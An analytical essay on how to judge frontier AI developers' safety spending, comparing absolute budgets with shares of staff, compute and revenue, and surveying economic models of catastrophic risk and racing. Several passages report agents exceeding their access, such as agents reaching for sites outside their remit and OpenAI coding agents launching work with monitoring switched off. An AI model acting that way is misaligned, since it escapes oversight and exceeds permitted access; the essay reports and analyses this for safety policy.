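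Revenue is also volatile at this stage. Anthropic's was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and, according to press reports, $16.8 billion in the third. A constant safety budget of $250 million a quarter would have been 5.3 percent of revenue, then 2.2 percent, then 1.5 percent. If customers left and revenue fell back to $4.7 billion, the same budget would again be 5.3 percent, and the company could announce that it had more than tripled the share of revenue it spends on safety.

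## Which denominator tracks risk

If a safety budget triples as a share of revenue because the company lost customers, it protects people no better than before. Whether another denominator would track risk more closely depends on what makes safety work necessary, which varies by task.

### How the cost of each task grows

Some safety work is largely one-off. If researchers find a training method that reliably stops models from cheating, they can reuse it on later models and for a thousand times as many customers. The cost of finding it depends on how hard the problem is. However, a method that works on one generation of models can fail on the next, so somebody has to keep checking it.

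Other work recurs with each model. Developers' safety policies typically schedule tests before deployment, during training and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, called for tests at least every time the effective compute used in training doubled. On that schedule, a 16-fold increase in compute requires only four more rounds of testing, and a thousandfold increase about ten. If every round used the same amount of compute, testing would use a shrinking fraction of the total even at a company that never skipped a test. In practice, later rounds probably use more compute, because testers need longer and harder tasks to find the limits of a more capable model.

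A third group of tasks grows with use. One example is Anthropic's automated screening of its internal agents, which usually takes only seconds per action, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The screening covered a billion decisions in August 2026, or about 370 every second. If people had spent ten seconds on each decision, Anthropic would have needed about 17,000 full-time reviewers, more than three times its entire staff. Screening at this scale therefore has to be automated, and ten times as many agents would need roughly ten times as much compute.

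As agent activity grows, the human part of this oversight can stay small only if reviewers read a smaller share of flagged transcripts. They now read 50 a week, about one in 2,000 of those the automated system flags. If agent activity grew tenfold and they still read 50, they would see one in 20,000. Keeping the original share would mean reading 500 a week, which would take about a dozen full-time reviewers at an hour per transcript. A company of Anthropic's size can easily afford that.

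Protecting customers also costs more as they use the product more. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that real-time classifiers can add over 20 percent to the cost of inference. If they had added 20 percent to the cost of everything Anthropic served to paying customers in the first half of 2026, they would have cost about $400 million, more than the estimated $356 million of compute for safety research. The true figure is probably lower, since a company can screen only its riskier traffic or build cheaper classifiers. Google DeepMind has written of its own agents that "it will take increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them."

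These categories overlap, since monitoring grows with use but also needs new work for each model. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026) describes how a monitor keeps evaluating a new model by the old one's behavior until someone updates the monitor's rules.

We can sort the invented company's safety staff in the same way. Suppose it released one model a year when it had 300 staff and now releases four a year, and its users have grown fiftyfold.

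| Task | What drives the cost | Early staff | Growth in the driver | Needed now at the early rate | Actual staff now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | Difficulty of the problem | 20 | None | 20 | 120 |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Models released | 4 | 4 times | 16 | 40 |
| Misuse safeguards | Users | 3 | 50 times | 150 | 140 |
| Total | | 27 | | 186 | 300 |

The company has 114 more safety workers than it needs overall, but it is ten short on misuse safeguards. That shortage doesn't show up in either its safety headcount of 300 or the 6 percent of staff who work on safety. The overall surplus also depends on aligning a model being no harder than it used to be. If the work has become seven times harder, the company needs 140 people for alignment and interpretability and 306 safety workers in all, six more than it has.

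### The argument for the amount

The case for judging a company by its absolute safety investment has three premises:

1. Safety knowledge isn't used up. A method that works for a company of 100 people also works for a company of 10,000.
2. The effort it takes to find that knowledge depends on how hard the problem is, and not on how many people the company employs.
3. Risk falls when a developer finds the knowledge and applies it.

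If all three hold, the amount of safety work determines how soon risk falls, and hiring more people for other work does no harm. Suppose a method takes 600 person-years to find. A company with 50 safety researchers among 500 staff would need 12 years. A company with 300 among 10,000 would need two, although only 3 percent of its staff work on safety, compared with 10 percent at the smaller company. The larger company could also publish the method, and the smaller one could use it for free.

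The second premise is doubtful when models keep changing, because a larger company usually trains more capable models, which may be harder to control. Even if the difficulty stayed the same, the company would still face a deadline. A safety method that takes two years to develop is too late if the company builds a model that needs it after one year. The pace of capability research sets that deadline, so safety investment has to be compared with capability research, not with the size of the sales force.

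The first premise is sounder, but reusing knowledge still takes labor, because engineers have to adapt a method to each new product and check that it still works. Adding people also doesn't always speed up the work, since some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Three hundred people would probably need more than two years to do what 50 people could do in 12 years.

A dollar amount given without a comparison can also sound larger than it is. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic has appointed the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its safety practices from inside the company, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. If safety took 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute throughout 2026, that share would cost about $712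 million a year at the first half's rate of spending, not counting salaries. Unless the $1 billion covers only new work, Anthropic could then invest that amount while cutting its safety spending by more than two thirds.

### The argument for the share

The rival argument starts from the work that creates the danger:

1. Capability research creates new hazards, because a more capable model can cause harm that earlier models could not.
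2. Finding and controlling each new hazard takes some safety work.
3. The safety work a company needs therefore grows with its capability research.

On this view, a company that expands capability research faster than safety work will build up unresolved hazards. Suppose 100 capability researchers create ten new hazards a year and 20 safety workers can deal with all ten. If the company grows to 400 capability researchers and 50 safety workers, it creates 40 hazards a year and deals with 25, so the backlog grows by 15 a year even though the safety team is two and a half times as large. Economists make a related point with a hazard function, which gives the probability of catastrophe per unit of time.

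OpenAI has endorsed something close to this standard. When David Robinson, its former safety transparency lead, criticized the company in October 2026, a spokesperson replied that OpenAI was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure," according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. This compares safety capacity with capability rather than with a fixed amount. Robinson argued that capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of alignment, so he and the company disagree more about whether OpenAI meets the standard than about what the standard should be.

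These premises concern only capability research, so they give no reason to count salespeople or the chips that serve customers. The critic who objected to the hypothetical company's 6 percent safety share used the wrong denominator for this argument, since the company's safety staff grew faster than its research staff.

Some capability research creates more hazards than the rest, which weakens the first premise. Making a model cheaper to run is less dangerous than making it better at finding flaws in other people's software, and one training run may create more hazards than a year of other projects. But a safety share gives every researcher or chip in the denominator the same weight.

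The second premise conflicts with the fact that safety knowledge can be reused. For example, when Anthropic blocked outgoing traffic from its clusters by default, it protected against many kinds of escape, including some that nobody had thought of. If four times as much capability research needs only twice as much safety work, a company can let its safety share fall by almost half and still keep up. Nobody has measured this relationship. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) points out that existing data may not even show whether automating AI research speeds up capabilities more than safety. It proposes tracking how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of labor.

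A steady ratio also shows only that safety staff has grown as fast as capability staff. If the original 27 safety workers were too few for 153 capability researchers, 212 safety workers for 1,200 researchers would be just as inadequate.

### Whether a small share weakens safety staff

Another argument for the share is that safety staff lose influence when they become a smaller part of a company, because a smaller fraction of meetings include one of them and colleagues hear their concerns less often. In the invented company, a randomly chosen project team of ten had a 61 percent chance of including a safety worker when safety was 9 percent of staff, and a 46 percent chance at 6 percent. Dividing by all staff does make sense for measuring influence, because salespeople and product managers also press for decisions, and many of them want an early launch.

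Jan Leike made the best-known complaint of this kind when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. He said that safety had lost ground to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). His team struggled to get chips despite OpenAI's public pledge of compute. His account supports the claim that safety staff had too little influence, but it doesn't show that their small numbers were the cause.

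Formal authority probably matters more than the size of the safety staff. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews the risks of new models. It also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the agreement of top executives. Tripling the safety staff at either company would not change those arrangements. More staff may still help indirectly, because a large team may find it easier to win and keep the power to stop a launch.

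### Four test cases

Changing one thing at a time at the invented company, while keeping its safety program fixed, shows how each denominator behaves. The company has 5,000 staff, including 1,500 in research and 1,000 in sales. It has $6 billion a year in revenue and spends $5 billion, of which $3 billion goes to compute, split equally between research and serving customers. Its safety program costs $120 million, half for its 300 staff and half for research compute.

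| Safety as a share of | At the start | Sales staff double | Research compute doubles | Merger with an identical company | Users grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Research staff | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Research compute | 4.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| All compute | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Spending | 2.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
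| Revenue | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Amount (safety staff) | 300 | 300 | 300 | 600 | 300 |

The last column assumes that revenue and the compute for serving customers also grow tenfold.

If sales staff make up a fifth of a company and their number doubles while other teams stay the same size, the safety team's share of all staff falls by a sixth, although the models and the research program haven't changed. That fall doesn't matter to someone worried about dangerous capabilities, but it does matter to someone worried about the safety team's influence inside the company, because the new salespeople will have opinions about launch dates. More sales may eventually lead to more misuse, but that risk is better tracked by growth in users.

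If research compute doubles while the safety program stays the same, the company can run twice as many capability experiments. For those who favor measuring safety's share, this is the most worrying case. Both staff measures and safety's share of revenue stay flat, but safety's share of research compute falls by half. That drop accurately reflects the added risk if hazards grow in proportion to compute, and overstates it if they grow more slowly.

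When two companies with the same safety budget and the same safety share merge, the share stays the same and the amount doubles, though no additional safety work is being done. If their safety teams had been working separately on the same problem, the merged company has 600 safety staff but not twice the knowledge. It may still gain, because it can now test one line of models instead of two and give the spare testers other work. If it dismisses one team as redundant, it loses little of the research that only needs doing once, but it may lose an independent check on the other team's results.

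If a company with 300 safety workers among 5,000 staff merges with one that has 300 among 1,000, the merged company's safety share is 10 percent. The first company appears to have improved from 6 percent and the second to have declined from 30 percent, although all 600 safety workers do the same work as before.

If users and revenue grow tenfold while safety spending stays flat, safety's share of revenue falls by 90 percent. That drop greatly overstates the added risk of a research model escaping, but it is about right for fraud, because the company needs roughly ten times as much screening. Safety's share of research compute doesn't reflect that need. Safeguard spending per user or per agent action would be a better measure here.

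Safety's share of research compute is the best single measure of whether safety keeps pace with capability research, because it changes only in the case where capability research expands. It would also reflect a shift proposed by the think tank IFP, which suggests that once automated AI research passes a risk threshold, policymakers should encourage companies to move resources into serving customers or into safety research. If the invented company moved $500 million of compute from capability research to serving customers, safety's share of research compute would rise from 4 to 6 percent, while its share of all compute would stay at 2 percent. Dangers that grow with use need a separate measure. For one-off research, no denominator is clearly better than the absolute amount of safety investment.

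### Required functions instead of shares

On one view, a company's safety program is adequate if someone performs every necessary function and someone else checks the work, whatever fraction of its employees work on safety. Airlines aren't judged by that fraction. An airliner needs two pilots no matter how many ticket agents the airline employs, and larger planes need more cabin crew.

Robinson argued for something similar in his essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken." He said AI companies should follow the example of busy airports and nuclear power plants, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. He objected in particular to iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that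 he wants AI companies to draw more on safety expertise from other fields, and that he says they need new science to ensure models behave safely when nobody is watching before they build much more capable systems. Neither request is for a larger safety team or a higher percentage of resources for safety.

Safety-critical industries use safety cases for this. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. OpenAI plans to require one for the monitoring of every category of workload, and to shut down automatically any workload that falls short, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). The company had found that some of its agents, though monitored themselves, were launching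 new work with monitoring switched off. No one could have detected this gap in coverage from the company's safety headcount or compute share.

Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, looked for this kind of gap. They applied three safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a generic frontier developer pieced together from public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Help Net Security reports that those disclosures named no owner for several functions, including the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model. They also named no one responsible for assessing catastrophic risk and filing quarterly reports on it, which California law requires. The disclosures named a role that could approve a model for temporary use before an audit was complete, but none that could withdraw it. Someone inside each company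 may well hold these responsibilities, but a developer could hire 100 more safety researchers without filling any of the gaps.

Regulators already work partly in these terms. OpenAI's (2026) Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the same California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute's index also mostly grades practices, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and protects whistleblowers. In its summer 2026 edition, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

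The comparison with nuclear power is weakest for the newest dangers. Engineers know how a reactor melts down, so they can list what has to go right. Nobody has a complete list for a model more capable than any that exists, as Robinson concedes when he asks for new science. The nuclear and airline industries also learned many of their rules from accidents, which gives some support to OpenAI's practice of learning from use. Robinson's answer, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, is that the harm from an irreversible loss of control would be much greater "than the harm ..." That is a good reason not to learn about loss of control by trial and error, but a weaker reason to avoid trial and error with spam or fraud.

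A list of functions also doesn't settle how much a company should spend. A company can assign misuse safeguards to a named executive and still have ten too few people to run them. Someone has to decide what counts as performing each function well enough, which in practice means setting an amount of staff or compute for each. Unlike a single total, separate amounts prevent a surplus of alignment researchers from hiding a shortage of people screening for fraud.

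### What the 2026 incidents can show

The companies with the most safety staff did not have the fewest accidents, as they should have if safety investment reduced harm in a simple way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged in 2026 that their agents had tried to reach websites outside their remit, according to The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*. McAleese's 2025 list credited the same four companies with technical safety staff and had no entry for xAI. This pattern does not show that safety researchers cause break-ins.

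Companies with large safety teams also tend to have more capable models and more agents at work, which gives them more chances for something to go wrong. A company whose agents cause ten incidents in ten billion actions has a lower incident rate than one whose agents cause two in 500 million. Some incidents also came from safety work itself, including the Hugging Face attack and Claude's break-ins, which happened during cybersecurity tests. A developer that never tested its models' hacking skills couldn't have had that kind of accident, but it would also have known less about what its models could do. Testing doesn't explain every case. The agent that gained access to Australia's Medicare website had the ordinary task of summarizing public data on medical spending, and it tried another route after the site refused it.

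Companies that search harder for incidents also find more of them. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about possible unauthorized activity by its agents, after a review of its data that reportedly costs over $500,000 a day. A company that never did such a review would have fewer incidents on record. A serious incident can also raise the measured safety investment of the company that caused it, since a month of this review would add about $15 million to OpenAI's safety spending on a broad definition.

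Even without these problems, there are too few companies for a meaningful comparison. If analysts ranked three developers by safety staff and again by incidents, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in six. The staff ranking would also be unreliable, because the available counts use different definitions. The incident ranking depends on which harms count. For example, xAI is missing from that list of companies with runaway agents, but its chatbot produced millions of sexualized images.

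The Future of Life Institute's grades can't fill the gap either, because they measure practices, not outcomes. They also cover evidence only up to June 3, 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and before Anthropic disclosed its break-ins.

Following one company over time would be more informative than comparing several. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would begin publishing regular reports on unexpected or unauthorized behavior by its AI (The Indian Express, *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*). If it also published how many actions its agents took, as Anthropic did for August, outsiders could calculate the rate of incidents per billion actions and see whether it fell as the safety program grew. They would still need to know whether OpenAI was searching for incidents as thoroughly as before. A falling rate of small break-ins would also be only indirect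 evidence about the risk of a catastrophe, which might happen in a different way.

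## What economic models say about constant and rising shares

Economists study catastrophic risk with models instead of incident counts. They make assumptions about how more effort on capability or safety changes the hazard, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, and then work out whether a constant safety share is enough.

### A hazard with two exponents

Let C be the effort a developer puts into capability research and S the effort it puts into safety, both measured as amounts, such as dollars of compute a year. A simple hazard is

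h = k · C^a / S^b

The constant k sets the overall level of the hazard. The exponent a describes how strongly capability research raises it. If a is 0.5, quadrupling C doubles the hazard; if a is 1, it quadruples the hazard. The exponent b describes how strongly safety work lowers the hazard. If b is 0.5, quadrupling S halves it.

A developer that keeps S fixed raises its hazard every time it expands capability research, unless a is zero. If it instead keeps S at a constant ratio r to C, then S = rC, and substituting gives

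h = (k / r^b) · C^(a − b)

With a constant share, the hazard h rises with C if a is larger than b, stays level if they are equal and falls if b is larger. When a is larger, safety has to outgrow capability research to keep the hazard from rising. To keep h level, S^b must rise by the same factor as C^a, so S must rise in proportion to C^(a/b). In continuously compounded terms, S has to grow a/b times as fast as C.

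The invented company spends $1.5 billion a year on research compute, including $60 million, or 4 percent, on safety. Suppose its spending on capability research quadruples from $1.44 billion to $5.76 billion, about as fast as Anthropic's compute bill rose in the year to mid-2026.

| a/b | What safety compute must do | Amount needed | Safety's share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Double | $120 million | 2.0% |
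| 1 | Quadruple | $240 million | 4.0% |
| 2 | Rise sixteenfold | $960 million | 14.3% |

If a/b is 0.5, the company can hold its hazard level after two more quadruplings with $480 million of safety compute, which is 0.5 percent of the total. A critic would wrongly see the fall from 4 percent as neglect. If a/b is 2, safety would need 40 percent of research compute after the second quadrupling and 73 percent after the third. No company could sustain that for long, so it would have to slow capability research to hold the hazard level.

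The arguments for the amount and for the share of safety work correspond to different values of a and b. If a is zero, capability research adds no danger and only the amount of safety work matters. If a equals b, the hazard depends only on the ratio of C to S.

A constant hazard of 1 percent a year adds up to about a 39 percent chance of a catastrophe within 50 years. For the total risk to stay small, the hazard has to fall, which at a constant share requires b to be larger than a. In that case, faster growth can reduce the total risk. Suppose the hazard starts at 1 percent a year, b exceeds a by 0.5, and both kinds of effort quadruple every year. The hazard then halves every year, and the total risk over all future years is about 1.4 percent. If both efforts quadrupled only every two years, the total would be about 2.9 percent, because people would spend twice as long at each level of hazard.

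### Safety spending in a growing economy

Economists first worked out these relationships for whole societies. In *Life and Growth* (2016), Charles Jones of Stanford modeled an economy that divides its researchers between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. The mortality rate in his model is ℓ^(−β), where ℓ is life-saving goods per person. Consumption doesn't appear in this formula, so a is zero. Mortality therefore falls as the economy grows, even if life-saving research keeps a constant share.

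Jones found that a society would still want to raise the share under plausible conditions, because extra consumption loses value as people get richer. He describes how fast with a number γ. If γ is 2, someone who becomes twice as rich gets only a quarter as much benefit from one more dollar, so giving up that dollar for a slightly longer life becomes more worthwhile. But the returns to saving lives also diminish as mortality falls. The life-saving share rises if γ is larger than 1 + β. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this shift a "pivot to safety" and notes that it is larger the faster consumption loses value. It also cites evidence from Jones's paper that the share of spending on health has risen dramatically.

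*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) added the danger that growth itself creates. Its hazard is proportional to C^ε / H^β, where C is consumption and H is the amount of safety goods, the same form as the simple formula above. With moderate parameters, risk first rises and then falls. A poor society values consumption too much to spend a lot on safety, so its hazard grows with its economy. Once it is rich enough, it moves scientists into safety work until the hazard declines. Aschenbrenner (2020) concludes that humanity may now be in the dangerous middle period, a "time of perils," and that faster growth would raise risk at first but improve humanity's long-run chances.

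Aschenbrenner's later versions, written with Philip Trammell, changed the hazard so that it depends on the share of output spent on safety. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the hazard is proportional to C^ε · x^β, where C is consumption, x is the fraction of output that society consumes and 1 − x is the fraction it spends on safety. If the safety share stays constant, the hazard rises with consumption. If ε is half of β, x has to halve each time consumption quadruples to keep the hazard constant. A society that consumed 98 percent of its output would have to cut that to 49 percent, raising its safety share from 2 to 51 percent.

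Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give two reasons why faster progress usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. Society spends less time at each level of technology, and richer people are willing to sacrifice more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, add that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. This depends on their premise that some dangerous technology already exists, so stopping growth isn't safe. It also depends on society making the sacrifice. A society that grew quickly but kept its safety share at 2 percent would get none of the second benefit.

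*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, this would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year for 20 years, provided the spending works. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. In most scenarios he considered, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was justified, even if society placed no value on future generations.

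Here the hazard is a function δ(x) that falls as society spends more on reducing it. The best amount to spend follows from a rule:

spending / consumption = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life / annual consumption

Effectiveness, the exponent b in the simple formula, is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Suppose b is 0.1, the annual risk is 0.1 percent and a life is worth 140 years of consumption. Society should then spend 1.4 percent as much on safety as on consumption. If γ is above 1, the value of life rises faster than consumption as people get richer, so the right share rises too, unless the risk or the effectiveness of the spending falls.

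These results don't transfer directly to a company. In the models, a planner who cares about everyone chooses the safety share, and it rises because people value extra consumption less as they get richer. Extra revenue doesn't lose value for a frontier developer's shareholders in the same way, and the company would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. So the models support a rising safety share for society, but they give no reason to expect companies to choose one.

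The formula chosen for the hazard also matters a great deal. *The Economics of p(doom)* considered hazards that rise with the logarithm of consumption or level off below an upper limit, rather than growing as a power of consumption. Increasing consumption from 100 to 400 raises a hazard proportional to the logarithm by about 30 percent, but quadruples one proportional to consumption itself (an exponent of 1).

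### One developer's compute over 18 months

Gan's model is closer to a frontier developer's situation because it describes how a company divides its compute, rather than how a society divides its output. It extends Gan's earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses the same assumptions about technology to study when a regulator can promise both a limit on risk and a date for finishing.

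The model covers the 18 months from when AI can take over coding to when it outperforms the best human experts. The developer devotes 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Safety therefore gets about 9 percent of research compute, somewhat more than the 6 percent that Anthropic reported for one week. Total compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold over the period. The developer uses its own AI models for research, so research also speeds up as they improve.

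Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers every later hazard. At the 5 percent share, the developer learns enough to halve the hazard about every eight months. The speed of learning, relative to that starting pace, is

0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%)

The first half of the formula is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a developer discovers by studying models already in use. The second half is learning that does need it, and this has diminishing returns. Doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent multiplies the second half by 1.41, which raises the total speed of learning from 1 to 1.21. To double that speed, the developer would have to put 45 percent of its compute into safety, nine times the original share.

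The hazard at any moment has two parts, state risk and step risk, and knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. State risk builds up each month that a developer operates a dangerous model, because each month brings new chances for misuse or loss of control. Step risk comes from each advance in capability, however long the advance takes. Adding up the hazard over the 18 months gives a 75 percent probability that people lose control of AI.

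That starting figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the probability to 40 percent, a figure the project had given for a somewhat different policy. All of Gan's probabilities follow from judgments like these and are useful for comparing ways to allocate compute, but none is an estimate of the real risk.

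Each of the alternatives below reduces the service customers receive over the 18 months by 11.5 percent. Capability research stays at 50 percent throughout.

| Safety's share of all compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% for about the first 12 months, then 5% | 52.1% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by about month 15 | 51.0% |

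A safety share of 14.8 percent instead of 5 percent lowers the risk by 17 points. Using more of the safety compute early lowers it by another 5 to 7 points. By Gan's formulas, the plan whose safety share falls from 25.8 to 5 percent uses about 5 percent less safety compute in total than the constant 14.8 percent share and leaves less risk.

Front-loading helps because knowledge lasts and because most of the danger comes late. AI-assisted research speeds up so much that, at full speed, the second half of the capability gain takes only the last three months. Gan assumes that three quarters of the hazard falls in that half. Safety work in the first year is therefore done in time to protect against nearly all of the hazard, while work in the last month comes too late for most of it. Diverting a percentage point of compute to safety also takes less service away from customers early on, because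 the company has much less compute then and its models are weaker.

Gan finds that safety compute should fall over time relative to the compute that serves customers, whereas societies in the growth models of Jones and Aschenbrenner spend a growing share on safety. The difference comes from Gan's assumptions that customers don't tire of extra service as they get richer, that the danger ends after 18 months, and that learning depends on safety's share of compute.

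That last assumption makes the speed of learning depend, by construction, on the share of compute given to safety rather than the amount. A developer that keeps safety at 5 percent therefore learns no faster after its compute grows eightfold, even though its safety compute has also grown eightfold.

Gan also ran a variant in which half of the learning grows with the square root of the amount of safety compute. A developer that keeps a constant 5 percent share then learns almost twice as fast by month 18 as it did at the start, and the probability of catastrophe at full speed falls from 75 to about 59 percent. Raising the share to 14.5 percent brings the probability down to 35 percent, compared with 58 percent in the main version. Front-loading becomes less attractive in this variant because extra compute makes later safety work more productive, just as it does for serving customers, but early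 knowledge still protects against more of the danger.

In this model, letting safety compute grow with the company is worth 16 points, the difference between 75 and 59. A fast-growing developer deserves credit for a constant share if ten times as many chips make safety researchers learn faster, but not if those researchers struggle to keep up with each new generation of models however many chips they have.

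The effect of extra safety compute on risk depends on its source. Taking it from customers leaves the capability schedule unchanged, while taking it from capability research slows the schedule. A slower schedule gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous model arrives, but it also keeps the company exposed for longer at each stage. Starting from a constant 14.8 percent share, a small further increase reduces the hazard by 25 percent more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. Safety's share of all compute would be the same either way, so an outsider would need to know safety's share of research compute to notice the difference.

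Slowing research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that a finished research program would free up. Gan finds that compute for safety should come from customers if they could use all the freed compute at once, and from both customers and capability research if they couldn't use any of it. Once research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, each point taken from it causes so little delay that research is the better source, however much of the freed compute customers could use. Anthropic's prospectus implies that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers in the first half of 2026, and Gan concludes that extra safety compute at such a company should come from slower capability research. But the 73 percent also includes free users and internal use, so the share that goes to research may be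 below 64 percent.

Other assumptions can matter more than any of these choices. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumed, the probability of catastrophe is 98 percent at full speed and 97 percent with a safety share of 14.5 percent. If it is one and a half times as productive, the probabilities are 51 and 31 percent. Nearly tripling the safety share can therefore cut the risk by almost nothing or by two fifths, depending on how productive safety research is. If the starting probability is 25 percent instead of 75, the best front-loaded plan leaves a risk of about 14 percent.

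A fixed safety share is harder to set well when safety research also advances capability. Gan looked for a constant split of compute that would do well under 13 models of how safety research might work. Where safety work doesn't advance capability, the chosen split leaves risk within 0.15 points of what a regulator with full knowledge could achieve with a constant split. Where each unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability compute, the gap is as large as 5.9 points. Regulators might therefore gain more from finding out how much a safety project advances capability than from finding out exactly how productive it is.

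### Competing developers

Gan's developer has no rivals, only a deadline. With rivals, the safety share depends on what each company expects the others to do.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, and safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. Their formula for a developer's safety is

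s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ), where p = B · X_p^β

X_s is the compute a developer spends on safety, and X_p is the compute it spends on performance, p. A and B are constants. The exponent θ makes safety harder to achieve as performance rises. The odds that the developer causes no disaster are s, so a developer with s = 9 has a 90 percent chance of avoiding one.

Combining the two equations gives odds of disaster proportional to X_p^(θβ) / X_s^α. This is the simple formula from the start of the section, with a = θβ and b = α. If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by a factor c, its safety is multiplied by c^(α − θβ).

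When α and β are both 0.5, the outcome depends on θ. The results below are for a developer that starts with s = 9 and quadruples all its compute while keeping its safety share constant.

| θ | a/b | Odds after quadrupling | Probability of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.7 | 93% |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 82% |

The share of compute that goes to safety stays constant in every case in the table. Depending on the case, the company becomes safer, stays as safe as before, or becomes nearly twice as likely to have a disaster.

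Jensen and colleagues then let identical developers choose their own shares and found the same threshold. Cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely exactly when θ is larger than α/β, that is, when a is larger than b. If chips get cheaper every year and a exceeds b, a disaster becomes more likely each year, even when each company responds sensibly to the others.

If one company gets compute so cheaply that nobody else can compete, it can win the race without much effort and spend the rest of its compute on safety. The probability of a safe outcome then approaches 100 percent. But a moderate subsidy often reduces safety, because it mostly helps the company race harder. Helping a company that is only slightly more cautious than its rivals can also reduce safety, although helping a much more cautious one usually improves it. This weakens the case for backing a developer because its safety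 share is slightly higher.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of doom, given that someone builds AGI, is higher. In this model, a low safety share is a response to competition and is weak evidence of how much the managers care about safety.

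Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk from AGI depends on the number of competitors. When there are few, extra resources can make AGI safer because companies spend some of them on safety, according to UChicago Harris's (2026) summary of the research. Above a critical number, extra resources make AGI less safe. In such markets, companies keep racing even though each expects to lose on average from the arrival of AGI, since a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. One company's credible promise to spend more on safety can slow its rivals too, which gives some support to binding commitments on safety investment.

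The same growth in spending could therefore be good or bad news, depending on how many companies are growing. The model also describes a single choice about resources rather than years of hiring and chip purchases, so it can't show how fast a safety budget should rise.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that choose how fast to advance but can't buy safety. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate outside their control. The danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold, not on the ratio between them. If capability is at 100 and the threshold is at 90, the gap is 10. If both quadruple, the gap is 40, although the threshold is still 90 percent of capability.

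When the firms are tied, they pause if they are slightly above the threshold but race if they are far above it. Faster safety research doesn't fully solve the problem, because a race remains possible even if the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can develop their models. So expanding a company's safety share while it still races would not be enough if the safety knowledge it needs comes from the wider field at the field's own pace. A related paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), separates the pressure on competing labs to race into impatience, harm that falls on others and the reward for arriving first, and measures the size of each.

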